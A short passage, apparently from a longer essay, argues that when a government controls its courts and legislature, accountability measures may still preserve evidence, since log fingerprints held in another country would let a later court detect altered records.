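If a government also controls its courts and legislature, these measures probably can't hold anyone accountable while it is in power, but they may still preserve evidence. Log fingerprints held in another country would let a later court check whether the records had been altered, provided someone had kept them.
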